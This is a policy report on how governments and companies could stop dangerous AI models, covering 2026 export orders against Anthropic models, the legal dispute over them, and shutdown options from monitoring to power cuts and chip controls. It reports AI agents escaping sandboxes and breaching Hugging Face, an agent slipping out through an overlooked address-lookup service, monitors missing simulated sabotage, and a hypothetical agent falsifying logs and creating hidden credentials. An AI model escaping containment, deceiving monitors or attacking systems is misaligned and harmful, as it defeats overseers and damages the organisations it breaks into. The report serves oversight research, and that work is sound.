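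The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained barred. Mythos 5, though less restricted, could return first because the government controlled who would use it, whereas Fable 5's safety depended on classifiers that officials still doubted.

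Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, and to the cloud platforms soon afterwards.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocked the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Fable passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also block more harmless requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints about restricted coding tasks and blocked questions on basic biology.

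Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, for testing before release.
- It would quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing capacity for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Accounts of the government's technical judgement differ. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since a strong safeguard may still fall short of what an agency requires. But if the original safeguards were that strong, the case for an emergency halt looks weaker.

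In early July, Mythos 5 was still limited to roughly 100 approved American organisations, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). The licence requirement had ended by then, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when to give its other American and foreign partners access.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

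Three days after the order, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the government's framework "facially plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A model's weights are a natural target for export control because a foreign government that obtained them could run its own copy. But Fable's weights never left the servers, so a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users. Rozenshtein suggested that the government might treat some of the model's answers as controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use certain items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. On that reading, a ban on all foreign access would be a precaution that the government could defend only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

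Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that argument a poor fit for the letter, which restricted the models themselves and did not name any controlled items that their answers might help produce. The essay also disputes the deemed-export theory. To make a deemed export, a company must "release" technology to a foreigner. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access isn't enough, because the foreigner has to learn something about the technology itself. Someone who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, not the weights, design or source code.

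The government might reply that users can extract a model's abilities through *distillation*, in which they send it a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that it can run. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The possibility of a laborious reconstruction has therefore not counted as a release.

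BIS's own record is an even bigger problem for the government. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if BIS already had that power. The firm also notes that section 744.22 concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's order covered every foreigner. But it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would misuse them.

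Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He also raised a possible free-speech objection, because American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

The critics have the stronger argument on remote access, mainly because BIS had held the same position for years. A judge still might not have ordered Fable back online that weekend, because judges are often reluctant to second-guess a national security finding in an emergency. Anthropic also had a strong reason to negotiate, since it would need the government's goodwill for its next model.

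Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The airlines in the DC-10 litigation had continued their suit after the ban ended, and so won a ruling that limited the FAA. No such ruling limits BIS, so it can try the same legal theory again.

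### How far the precedent goes

In 2026, one American official stopped a worldwide service in an evening, because a single company controlled access to the weights and was under American jurisdiction. By comparison, grounding the 737 MAX worldwide had taken a few dozen national authorities.

Other developers noticed the order. At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on 26 June, before releasing them more widely in July. Kessler told Congress the same month that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary scheme. Someone familiar with the order described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Such an order gives the government much of the leverage of a licensing law, but developers don't know in advance what they have to prove, and an administration can use it against a company it dislikes while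 sparing that company's rivals. Just Security notes that the choice of Anthropic prompted speculation about this kind of selective treatment. Congress could fix these problems by passing a law that creates a power to halt AI and requires published standards for its use.

An export power is also poorly suited to shutting down a dangerous AI model. It covers foreigners' access, so it would not clearly apply to a model that Americans were misusing at home. Lutnick's letter named two models, but by Anthropic's account, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 could also do everything in Amazon's report that had alarmed the government. Opus 4.8 kept running, and Kimi's Chinese developer had no reason to obey the US Commerce Department.

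Fable had been available for three days when the letter arrived. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, thousands of people might have had copies by then. Lutnick could have told Anthropic to stop distributing the weights, but those copies would have kept working. The order would also have been harder to defend legally, because the export regulations exempt software that has already spread widely.

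The letter didn't require Anthropic to switch the models off inside the company either. Its American employees could lawfully keep running both, and presumably did while testing the new classifier. If officials had feared what the model might do on its own inside Anthropic's data centres, they would have needed a different legal power.

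## Who could stop a running AI model, from its developer to the power company

Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic controlled the models and agreed to switch them off. If a developer refused, or didn't know that its model was doing damage, officials would need someone else to act, such as the data centre operator or the power company.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, arranges the options in the United States for stopping AI agents that have escaped human control as a ladder of six steps. *AI agents* are models connected to software tools so that they can carry out long tasks by themselves.

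| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | Developer or deployer | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Cutting network access voluntarily or revoking credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Model shutdown | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
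| 4. Facility shutdown | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, landlords of shared data centres | One missed connection is enough to defeat it, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| 6. Power disconnection | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

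A developer needs no official power to monitor its agents, revoke their credentials (passwords and digital keys) or shut down a model, because it is acting on its own systems or under its own contracts. It can often act within minutes, but it first has to know that something is wrong.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents had escaped from a *sandbox*, an environment closed off from the internet, where OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds of them joined the attack, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

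*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) dates the agents' first recorded action to 9 July. By 11 July the agents were inside the systems that run Hugging Face's live service, and on 13 July Hugging Face cut off their access. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had attempted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day, not yet knowing that the agents were its own. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI had found a break-in on its own systems by 19 July and begun revoking the credentials involved. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel other credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were dealing with the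 same incident. OpenAI then moved to shut the agents down.

From 9 July, OpenAI had the legal right and technical means to stop these agents, but for eleven days it didn't know they were attacking anyone. A law letting officials order a shutdown would not have helped during those days, because the officials wouldn't have known which company to instruct. Aviation regulators rarely have this problem, because after a crash they know at once which type of aircraft to look at.

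Hugging Face could protect only itself, because blocking the agents did not stop them from running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### OpenAI's pauses and its 30-minute rule

After the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes these measures and reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was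 still on hold. No regulator had ordered these measures, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

OpenAI also changed how it monitors its agents. It had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of one) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive AI systems, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the inference compute it monitors.

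OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. In the most serious cases, the alert pages staff, who must pause the activity unless they confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If they can't agree on what they are seeing, they must stop the agent, much as they would under a permit system.

According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI may be right, but it's easier to design an alarm for an attack that has already happened. An incident on 20 September was a better test of the new rules.

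An agent in training was working on a search task with a stored copy of the web. It found that it could still send messages out through the service that looks up internet addresses, and it used that service to question a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the chatbot correctly named the capital of France and the agent then sent eighteen more questions.

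Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed. The failure left staff confused about whether the run should have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, five times the 30 minutes that the rule allows for serious cases.

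The agent did little harm this time. But in July, according to Willison, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator control over several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in less than 13 hours, so a delay of two and a half hours could be harmful.

OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, eleven days later according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences. Some escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed.

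METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, had also found weaknesses during a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, The Straits Times reports.

Anthropic has published results from a test of its own sabotage monitoring, in which it ran 40 simulated attacks past the monitor ten times each. According to Axios, the monitor never caught half of the attacks and caught only eight every time. It caught the other twelve on some attempts. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results may not reflect how often real sabotage would get through. But a developer that relied on this monitor alone would have to expect it to miss some attacks.

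### Whether a company will switch off a product it sells

*Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI risk, argues that AI companies have explained away warning signs instead of taking models offline, and that it is hard to get a company to turn off something that earns revenue.

OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against this, because they delayed its most important research and it says the security work came at great cost. But they mainly affected training and internal testing, not products with paying customers. Fable 5 is the better test, because Anthropic kept it running until officials sent a legal order. Anthropic believed the officials were wrong and may have been right, but a company that misjudges its own product's safety will often believe the same thing. The claim about revenue therefore looks stronger than the claim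 that developers ignore every warning.

Even a willing developer can't switch off a copy of its model if a customer holds the weights. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model's weights for private use, retrains the model for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent on leased computers in a shared data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates new credentials as it goes. It also sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

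The scenario is invented, but it shows a real gap between open and closed weights. The weights in it have never been public, yet the developer is no more able to stop the agent than if they had been.

The firm in the story could at least stop the agent once it learned the truth, if it had prepared. Salesforce's MuleSoft unit sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials involved. Salesforce says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Like any such tool, it would have trouble blocking credentials the agent had created elsewhere without anyone's knowledge.

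Most companies seem less well prepared than this. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% of whom said their organisations had no tested way to stop an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products and benefits from such a finding, but the problem would still be common if the true figure were half as high.

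### Cloud providers and data centres

If neither the developer nor its customer acts, the data centre operator can switch the machines off. The operator needs to know which machines are running the agent, but doesn't need to understand the agent itself. A cooperative operator could act in minutes, relying on its contract with the customer.

An unwilling AI operator is harder to stop in the United States than an unwilling airline, because no agency licenses the running of AI models and so none can suspend a licence. Colgan and colleagues conclude that the realistic route is through the courts. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and in urgent cases without hearing the other side. But someone must first find a law that the operator or its customer is breaking and present evidence that serious harm is imminent. In the Brown scenario, the best evidence would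 be in logs that the agent had falsified.

The cloud market is fairly concentrated, so a shutdown order could cover much of it if a few operators obeyed. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) cites Synergy Research Group's market shares for the third quarter of 2026, with Amazon at 26%, Microsoft at 19% and Google at 16%. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) adds Oracle and Alibaba at 4% each, SpaceX (which now includes the AI developer xAI) at 3%, and Anthropic and CoreWeave at 2% each.

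| Orders obeyed | Share of the market stopped | Residual activity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) | 61% | 39% |
| 8 (the above plus Oracle, Alibaba, SpaceX, Anthropic, CoreWeave) | 76% | 24% |

These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because they measure spending on all cloud services, and AI accounts for only about a third of that. Nobody would switch off most of the world's cloud computing to stop one agent. Stopping a single closed-weight model would take far fewer orders. Even Fable 5, which three large clouds also offered, would have needed only four. But the figures also understate the problem, because they leave out computers that companies own and run for themselves, including those of AI developers.

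AI developers are also becoming harder to distinguish from the cloud companies that could cut them off. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies for the first time that quarter. A regulator that relied on cloud companies to refuse service to dangerous developers would increasingly be relying on developers to police themselves or one another.

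The 2024 proposal by Heim and colleagues to regulate AI through cloud providers mainly targeted training, which is easy to spot because of its size. Inference needs far less hardware, so, as Colgan and colleagues point out, the sites that could run a model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it. To a provider, a rogue agent would look like any of the thousands of paying customers who use a modest number of chips.

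Identity checks would help a cloud provider comply with an order that named a customer. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report foreigners training large models that could assist cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without issuing a final rule. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement, but the identity checks rested on an order he had signed in January 2021.

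Even if finalized, the rule would have been of limited use against a runaway agent. It concerned foreign customers, and the firm in the Brown scenario could easily be American. The agent also uses the firm's verified billing account, so a provider that had checked every customer's identity would still find nothing suspicious.

### Cutting the network connection

Disconnecting a data centre from the internet leaves the agent running but prevents it from reaching anyone outside. That may be enough if the agent does its damage by breaking into other organisations. Disconnection could also preserve evidence that a power cut might destroy.

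Disconnecting the building would require action by the carriers that link it to the rest of the internet, the exchanges where networks meet, and the landlord, if several tenants share the site. Each could cut its own link very quickly, as Egypt's providers did in 2011. But Egyptian law gave the authorities clear power over those providers, and Colgan and colleagues describe the equivalent American powers as ill-suited to the purpose, untested, or both.

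Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities, but only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. A president might be willing to make that proclamation if an AI system were attacking the power grid. It would be much harder to justify if an agent were extorting money from a few hundred companies, and a carrier that doubted the order was legal might want a court's opinion before cutting off its customers.

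A network cut also has to be complete. In September OpenAI believed it had closed off its training environment from the live internet, but the agent got out through an address-lookup service the engineers had overlooked. OpenAI had designed that environment and could inspect every part of it. Officials hurrying to isolate an unfamiliar building, which might have wireless or satellite links as well as cables, would be more likely to miss something.

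### When a power cut would be useful

Cutting the electricity seems to be the only method that works on any computer regardless of its software, but Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law. The best-known federal emergency power over electricity, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, is meant to get electricity to customers in a crisis, not to cut one off. It lets the energy secretary order companies to connect facilities and to generate and deliver power.

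The paper considers a moderately dangerous agent that is running on hardware investigators have located and that nobody has managed to stop by other means. It doesn't base its case on a threat to civilisation, because it assumes that officials facing one might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

Colgan and colleagues argue that failures of the five earlier steps wouldn't be independent, because a capable agent could cause them all by falsifying records or deceiving the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. If the failures were independent and each step had a one-in-ten chance of failing, all five would fail together once in 100,000 emergencies. But if one runaway agent in a hundred could defeat all five, officials would need the utility at least once in every hundred emergencies, a thousand times as often.

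This is a good reason not to multiply small probabilities together and stop worrying, but it also weakens the case for relying on a power cut. An agent able to defeat its developer, its operator, and the network carriers may well be able to copy itself to other computers, and the paper acknowledges that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than officials can find it. A power cut is therefore most useful against an agent capable enough to have beaten the earlier steps but still confined to one place. There may not be many such cases, though human failures could produce more, for example if a bankrupt firm left an agent running and nobody would take responsibility for it.

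### Backup power

Data centre owners spend heavily to keep their computers running when grid power fails. Batteries take over immediately, and diesel generators follow. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running this way after losing their grid connection.

Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, has had at least two episodes of this kind. In July 2024 a transmission line failed, and about 1.5 gigawatts of demand suddenly disappeared from the grid as data centres switched to their own power. In the summer of 2025 a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County, and the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

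The agent might keep running on backup generators for days after a utility obeyed an order to cut the power. Officials would also have to stop the generators, so they would need to get the operator's cooperation or send people into the building. If they could do either, they could probably switch off the computers directly.

They might instead wait for the fuel to run out. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 50-megawatt data centre would use about 12,500 litres an hour. A large road tanker carries around 30,000 litres, enough for less than two and a half hours, so the site would need frequent deliveries to keep running. Police can turn back the tankers, and the data centre would then stop once its on-site tanks were empty, probably after a day or more, or later if the operator had shut down unneeded machines to save fuel.

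Some of the newest AI sites also generate their own electricity. occamedge's *Dark Gigawatts* describes a fleet of rented generating equipment at SpaceX's Colossus site, and says the public record doesn't show how much of the fleet's capacity is in reserve. Where a site can run without the grid, the utility can't shut it down, and officials would have to turn to the fuel supplier instead.

Suddenly disconnecting a data centre can also affect people outside the emergency. 404 Media reports that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago when one data centre disconnected from PJM, the grid that serves 67 million customers across thirteen states. Grid operators have to balance supply and demand second by second, and a large data centre uses as much power as a city, so they would want some warning before disconnecting several at once.

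### Rules for disconnecting large customers

Grid operators are preparing to cut power to data centres to protect the grid. Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, mainly because legislators feared that new data centres would overload the state's grid. The law applies to customers that draw 75 megawatts or more and connect after the end of 2025. Utilities must have the equipment and procedures to cut power to these customers in a load-shedding emergency, when the grid operator disconnects some customers to keep the grid from collapsing.

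PJM has a similar plan. From June 2027 it will pay data centres of 50 megawatts or more and cut them off during shortages, usually with 30 minutes to a few days of warning, according to ZURB's technology newsletter *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*.

These measures would make a deliberate shutdown easier because they identify the largest sites, put equipment in place, and give utilities experience in using it. But both are meant to reduce demand on the grid, and a data centre can do that by switching to diesel generators while its computers keep running. The Texas law lets the grid operator tell large customers to start their backup generators before it cuts off anyone else. Smaller sites fall below both thresholds, although a few megawatts would be enough to run many copies of a model.

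The legal trigger is also a problem. Texas's Senate Bill 6 covers electricity shortages, so it would not apply to a runaway AI agent when power is plentiful, even if the utility had a working switch for the data centre and an official wanted it used.

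## Chip supply as a means of control

A utility or data centre operator can stop only the computers at the sites it supplies or runs. Most of those sites get their AI chips from the same few suppliers, so a government could affect far more computing with fewer legal orders by directing them at those suppliers. But chipmakers don't run the chips they sell, so if Nvidia stops selling to a customer, the chips that the customer already owns keep working.

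Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for controlling AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that governments can control computing power more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, which people can copy and share. A chip is a physical object, so its owner can keep others from using it. Large AI projects often need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. Officials can also measure computing capacity, and a few companies dominate several steps of chip production.

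### The companies and governments in the supply chain

A chip factory uses lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. AI processors also need *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data quickly enough to keep it working.

| Step | Main companies | Concentration | Home governments |
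|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | One supplier | Netherlands |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel; SMIC in China | TSMC makes most AI processors | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three companies make nearly all of it | South Korea, United States |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Microsoft; Huawei in China | Nvidia is well ahead | United States, China |

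The number of companies matters more for a halt than their exact market shares, which depend on what analysts count as an advanced chip. Google, Amazon and Microsoft now design AI chips for their own data centres, which makes design less concentrated. But they rely largely on TSMC to make the chips, so a government that could instruct TSMC wouldn't need a separate order for each designer. Huawei is the main exception, because its AI chips are made on older lithography machines in Chinese factories, and only the Chinese government could order those factories to stop.

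The United States claims authority over certain foreign goods made with American technology or production equipment, under the foreign direct product rules described in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. Its export controls therefore apply to the processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia. Some chipmaking machines can fall under American control if they contain any American content.

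The Netherlands licenses exports of ASML's machines under its own rules. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would compel American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

### How slowly a sales halt takes effect

Suppose every chipmaker stopped selling tomorrow. If a fraction *f* of installed chips fails permanently each year, the share still working after *t* years is

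(1 − *f*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

Operators publish more about faults than about permanent losses, so the available figures probably overstate *f*. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a cluster of 3,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI) whose average time between failures peaked at 56.6 hours. That comes to about 155 failures a year, or 5.2% of the chips if each failure hit a different chip. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI systems, where many failures required vendor repair.

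| If every failure were permanent | Still working after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2% a year (3,000-GPU cluster) | 95% | 90% |
| 2% a month (IBM, low end) | 78% | 62% |
| 5% a month (IBM, high end) | 54% | 29% |

Even in the bottom row, more than half the chips are still running after a year with no repairs. In practice, many faults need only a restart. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that Meta restarted one training run on 992 chips more than 105 times, about once every 14 hours.

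Owners also need spare capacity for ordinary faults. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui and Ranjan, 2025) studied two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, a large American system, and projected that larger systems would need 5–20% more hardware to cope with failures. After a sales halt, owners could use some of that hardware as replacements.

The order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX applied to aircraft already in service. If the FAA had stopped only new deliveries, all 387 existing aircraft could have kept flying.

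Orders to companies further up the chain take even longer to affect supply. If TSMC stopped production, chips already in warehouses or awaiting packaging could still reach customers. If ASML stopped selling EUV machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it has, although it would eventually need ASML's spare parts and engineers. A government can use a single order by targeting ASML, but it may wait years for the effect.

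### What a sales halt can prevent

A sales halt does much more to limit future computing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a 2025 projection that AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. If sales stopped at the start of such a period and 5.2% of chips failed each year, capacity after two years would be 0.9 times its starting level instead of ten times, a reduction of 91%. If capacity would otherwise only have doubled each year, the reduction would still be more than three-quarters.

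One of MIRI's plans, a *chip production moratorium*, relies on this effect. It would pause production of new AI chips worldwide. The few dozen advanced factories that make them are expensive, large and fragile. Rival countries could use satellite images and electricity data to check that a factory had closed. According to the paper, there is no technological obstacle to the moratorium, and one country might even impose it alone as a last resort.

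MIRI argues that a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without controls on existing chips. That seems optimistic, because it requires that the chips needed for dangerous AI don't exist yet, and better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. MIRI acknowledges that the plan's effectiveness depends on how soon governments act. If computing capacity grows 3.2-fold a year, waiting one year would leave 3.2 times as much of it outside the moratorium. A moratorium also wouldn't have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI already had the chips they ran on.

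### H200 licences for China

The United States has used its position in the supply chain mainly against China. Since October 2022, companies have typically needed a licence from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, to sell advanced AI chips there (NPR, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received 25%. The following month, a BIS rule replaced the presumption that officials would refuse such sales with case-by-case review, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register, buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

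By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

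These approvals show how much a chokepoint depends on the policy of whoever controls it. BIS had the authority to refuse the sales throughout, but the president preferred to allow them. Withdrawing a licence can also stop only chips that haven't yet been delivered, and won't turn off those a Chinese company has already installed.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore data centre company that bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba. These details come from NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg and The Next Web. American officials suspect that the company diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

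The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. It later asked Nvidia for sales records, inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. By June 2025 Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. But the department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to companies on that list.

By then the case had become a political scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of spying for China. China called the spying accusations groundless, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

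Nvidia imposed its own sales ban 17 months before the government's listing. A supplier that wants to refuse a customer can act quickly because it doesn't have to publish a legal finding. But Nvidia profits from these sales, and it may have influenced the investigation. Lau and colleagues describe New York Times reporting that Commerce agents spent months on the case until Nvidia's legal team contacted them, and that the Justice Department then took over. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

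Specialists disagreed about what the listing added. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that it would barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia processors, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan, because it lacked a special designation covering foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that another rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. In that case, the listing would have a practical effect because officials refuse licences for listed companies by default.

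The sales ban and the listing did not switch off any chips that Megaspeed already had. Malaysia can act more directly because the company operates data centres on its territory. Its government said it would tell data centres not to host or serve Megaspeed or the six other companies listed that day. If the data centres obey, chips already in service could stop running for those companies.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

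For several years, Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best American chips appeared able to rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

BIS released a rule against this practice on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use advanced chips to provide more than a set amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The limit is roughly the capacity of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Months earlier, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of more than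 a thousand times that many chips to Chinese buyers.

Unlike a sales ban, the rule can apply to chips that are already running. If a foreign data centre changes its customers and begins providing computing above the limit to a Chinese company, it needs a licence to continue, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. If a data centre won't tell its supplier who its customers are, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

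The rule still gives BIS no way to turn off the machines itself. A Malaysian operator that ignores the deadline can keep them running, but it risks losing access to future American chips. This threat may work while each new generation of chips is much better than the last, but it would do little to deter an operator that needed its current chips for only a few more weeks.

BIS also made chip factories responsible for checking their customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that fabricators and packagers need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. A new designer from a country such as Israel, which is outside the favoured groups, needs American approval before a company like TSMC can deliver the designer's chips without a licence.

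The legal basis for controlling rentals is uncertain. BIS now claims that its rules have prohibited these rentals since 2023. But it had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, and had supported a bill that would have given it the power to control rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS also reversed its position on remote access to Anthropic's models.

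The government has a better argument for the November rule than it had against Anthropic, because the rule concerns physical chips that American controls already cover. A law would still be safer than a disputed interpretation. Nvidia supports legislation that would give the rule explicit authority, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*.

### Registers and location checks

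Officials can halt chips already sold only if they know where the chips are. Sastry and colleagues propose an international register of AI chips, to which manufacturers and resellers would report each transfer. Inspectors could compare the register with the chips in a data centre. According to MIRI's paper, there is no technological obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers or inspecting data centres, but international tracking will be harder if it starts later.

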